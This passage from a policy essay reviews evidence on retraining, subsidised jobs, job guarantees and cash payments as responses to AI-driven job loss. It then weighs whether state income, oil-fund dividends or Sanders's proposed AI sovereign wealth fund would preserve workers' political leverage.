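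Training tied to a particular industry has a better record. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2022) reviewed randomised trials of programmes that screened low-wage applicants, taught them skills for occupations with vacancies, and helped them with problems such as transport. Earnings rose by roughly 12% to 34%. One programme, Year Up, gave people aged 18 to 24 six months of classes and then a six-month internship. In a trial that allocated places by lottery among 2,544 applicants, those given a place were earning 53% more than the others about a year and a half after the draw, according to *Bridging the Opportunity Divide for Low-Income Youth* (Fein and Hamadyk, 2018). Year Up cost about $28,000 per person, and employers paid much of this because they wanted the interns.

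That dependence on employers is a strength as long as they are hiring. Year Up prepared people for office work in fields such as information technology and finance, where AI can now do many junior tasks. The trial shows that good training can get people into existing jobs, but a repeat in 2026 might need to cover different occupations.

Subsidised jobs, which Casar's bill would fund, reliably employ people while the subsidy lasts. *Can Subsidized Employment Programs Help Disadvantaged Job Seekers?* (Cummings and Bloom, 2020) compared 13 American programmes. Most raised employment and earnings at first, but only some had effects that lasted after the subsidised job ended. If ordinary employers no longer wanted these workers, the government would have to keep paying the subsidy.

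A small Austrian trial tested something closer to that. In *Employing the Unemployed of Marienthal* (2022), Kasy and Lehner evaluated a job guarantee for people in one town who had been out of work for more than a year. They divided 62 participants into matched pairs and randomly chose which member of each pair would start first. Those who had started had more income, security and daily structure than those still waiting, and felt more valued by others, but their physical health was no better. These benefits are close to what people fear losing when AI takes over their work, though such a small trial in one town can't show what a national programme would achieve.

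The research organisation OpenResearch ran the largest recent American trial of cash payments, with funding from OpenAI's Sam Altman among others. It gave 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, and a comparison group of 2,000 people $50 a month. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports that people who got $1,000 a month worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group, and that the share in the labour force was 2 percentage points lower. Their earnings, excluding the payments, were about $1,500 a year lower, so they still gained most of the $12,000 a year they received.

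The money gave recipients more freedom to wait for a suitable job, and they spent longer between jobs, but the researchers found no clear improvement in the quality of the jobs they took. A payment of $1,000 a month would replace a fifth of the income of an adjuster who earns $5,000 a month. Paying that amount to all of the roughly 270 million American adults would cost some $3.2 trillion a year. A 3% tax on AI sales could raise that only if those sales were more than three times the size of the American economy.

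Nearly all of these results come from people who could still find other work. The retraining trials measured how quickly participants moved into jobs that employers wanted to fill, and most recipients in the OpenResearch trial worked while they received the money. The Austrian participants are a partial exception because they had long been unemployed, but most of their neighbours still had jobs and paid taxes. No trial has tested how payments affect people in an economy with little demand for human labour.

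### Whether income from the state preserves agency

Kulveit and colleagues warn that taxing AI and sharing the proceeds would move the problem from the economy to the state. People with little influence as workers would rely on the government to use its power over AI companies on their behalf, but a government that no longer needed their taxes or labour, and had to pay to support them, would have less reason to do so.

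This would weaken people in two ways. A government that depended on AI companies for revenue would have a strong reason to listen to them, and people who depended on the government for food and rent would risk more by opposing it.

Oil states are the nearest comparison. Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) used data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997 and found that oil-exporting states tended to be less democratic. One explanation is that people who pay little tax demand less of their rulers. Kuwait, for example, gives its citizens generous benefits and public jobs. In May 2024 its emir dissolved the elected parliament and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years.

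But oil money does not always have this effect. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) followed countries over much longer periods and found no general tendency for oil to make them less democratic. Many oil states were authoritarian before they found oil. Norway was already a stable democracy when companies struck oil there in 1969, and has remained one. It put its oil revenue into a public fund now worth around $2 trillion and aims to spend only about 3% of the fund's value a year. That pays for roughly a quarter of the government's budget, so the state still depends on taxing wages and purchases.

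Norway is good evidence that strong institutions can survive large oil revenues. It is much weaker evidence about an AI economy, because oil didn't replace Norwegian workers. They still run the hospitals, schools and businesses, and their unions can still strike. Norwegians therefore kept the leverage that Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose.

Alaska comes closer to paying its citizens instead of taxing them. It abolished its income tax in 1980 and has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022) found no fall in overall employment from the dividend, though part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points.

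Alaskans had less control over the payments. During a budget shortfall in 2016, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for the dividend, which fell to $1,022 per person. The state's supreme court upheld the cut the next year, because the legislature has to approve the dividend like any other spending. In 2018 voters elected Mike Dunleavy, who had promised much larger payments. Yet the 2025 dividend was $1,000, according to the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary*, the same nominal amount as the first one 43 years earlier. Neither the freedom to vote and protest nor the programme's popularity guaranteed the income. Most Alaskans had wages to live on when the state cut it.

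Ramamurti observes that American lawmakers have proposed ways to compensate workers but few ways to give them more power over how employers use AI. The 2026 bills fit that description. Six months of benefits would let an adjuster refuse a bad job, but she could bargain over AI only if an employer still wanted to employ her.

### Public ownership of AI companies

In June, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would require AI companies with at least $200 million in annual receipts to give half their shares to a government fund. The fund would pay out 5% of its average value each year. Altman has also suggested a public wealth fund, and OpenAI has proposed that governments consider higher taxes on capital gains and corporate income and new taxes on automated labour, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How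 Is Elusive*.

Sanders estimates that the fund could raise $7 trillion. Five percent of that is $350 billion, or about $1,000 a year for each American. An adjuster who lost a $60,000 salary would get back a sixtieth of it. The headline of Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) gives a monthly figure, which would require twelve times as much money. The article also objects that the tax would lower the value of the companies facing it, so the fund might never reach $7 trillion.

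Unlike a token tax, the fund would grow with the value of AI companies even if the price of AI fell. Besides providing income, public ownership could support technical oversight, because the government would have votes as a shareholder. Seven commissioners would cast those votes and appoint representatives to company boards. Roll Call (2026) reported in June that Sanders told reporters this would let Americans prevent AI developments that harm them. The board representatives could press for more safety testing or oppose a product that would replace many workers.

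It is less clear whether they would use that power for workers. The fund would earn more if companies sold more AI, including agents that replace adjusters, and every household would receive part of the return. The government would also own half the shares in companies it regulates. Norway avoids much of this conflict by investing its fund abroad, in thousands of companies. Sanders's fund would hold shares in a single domestic industry. If that industry produced most of the country's income, the government would depend on it even more than oil states depend on oil.

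The adjuster would have one vote among all citizens in choosing who appoints the commissioners, and no vote in the companies. Shares given directly to each person would be that person's property, and would be harder for a legislature to take away than a yearly payment. But when Russia gave citizens vouchers to exchange for shares in state companies in 1992, many people who needed cash sold the vouchers cheaply, and ownership soon became concentrated. A ban on selling would prevent this, though most small shareholders would still have little influence over managers.

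A public fund would also need protection from later governments. Alaska's constitution stops the legislature from spending the money originally paid into its fund, but it doesn't protect the dividend. Congress could create Sanders's fund by ordinary law, and a later Congress could change the payments or sell the shares the same way.
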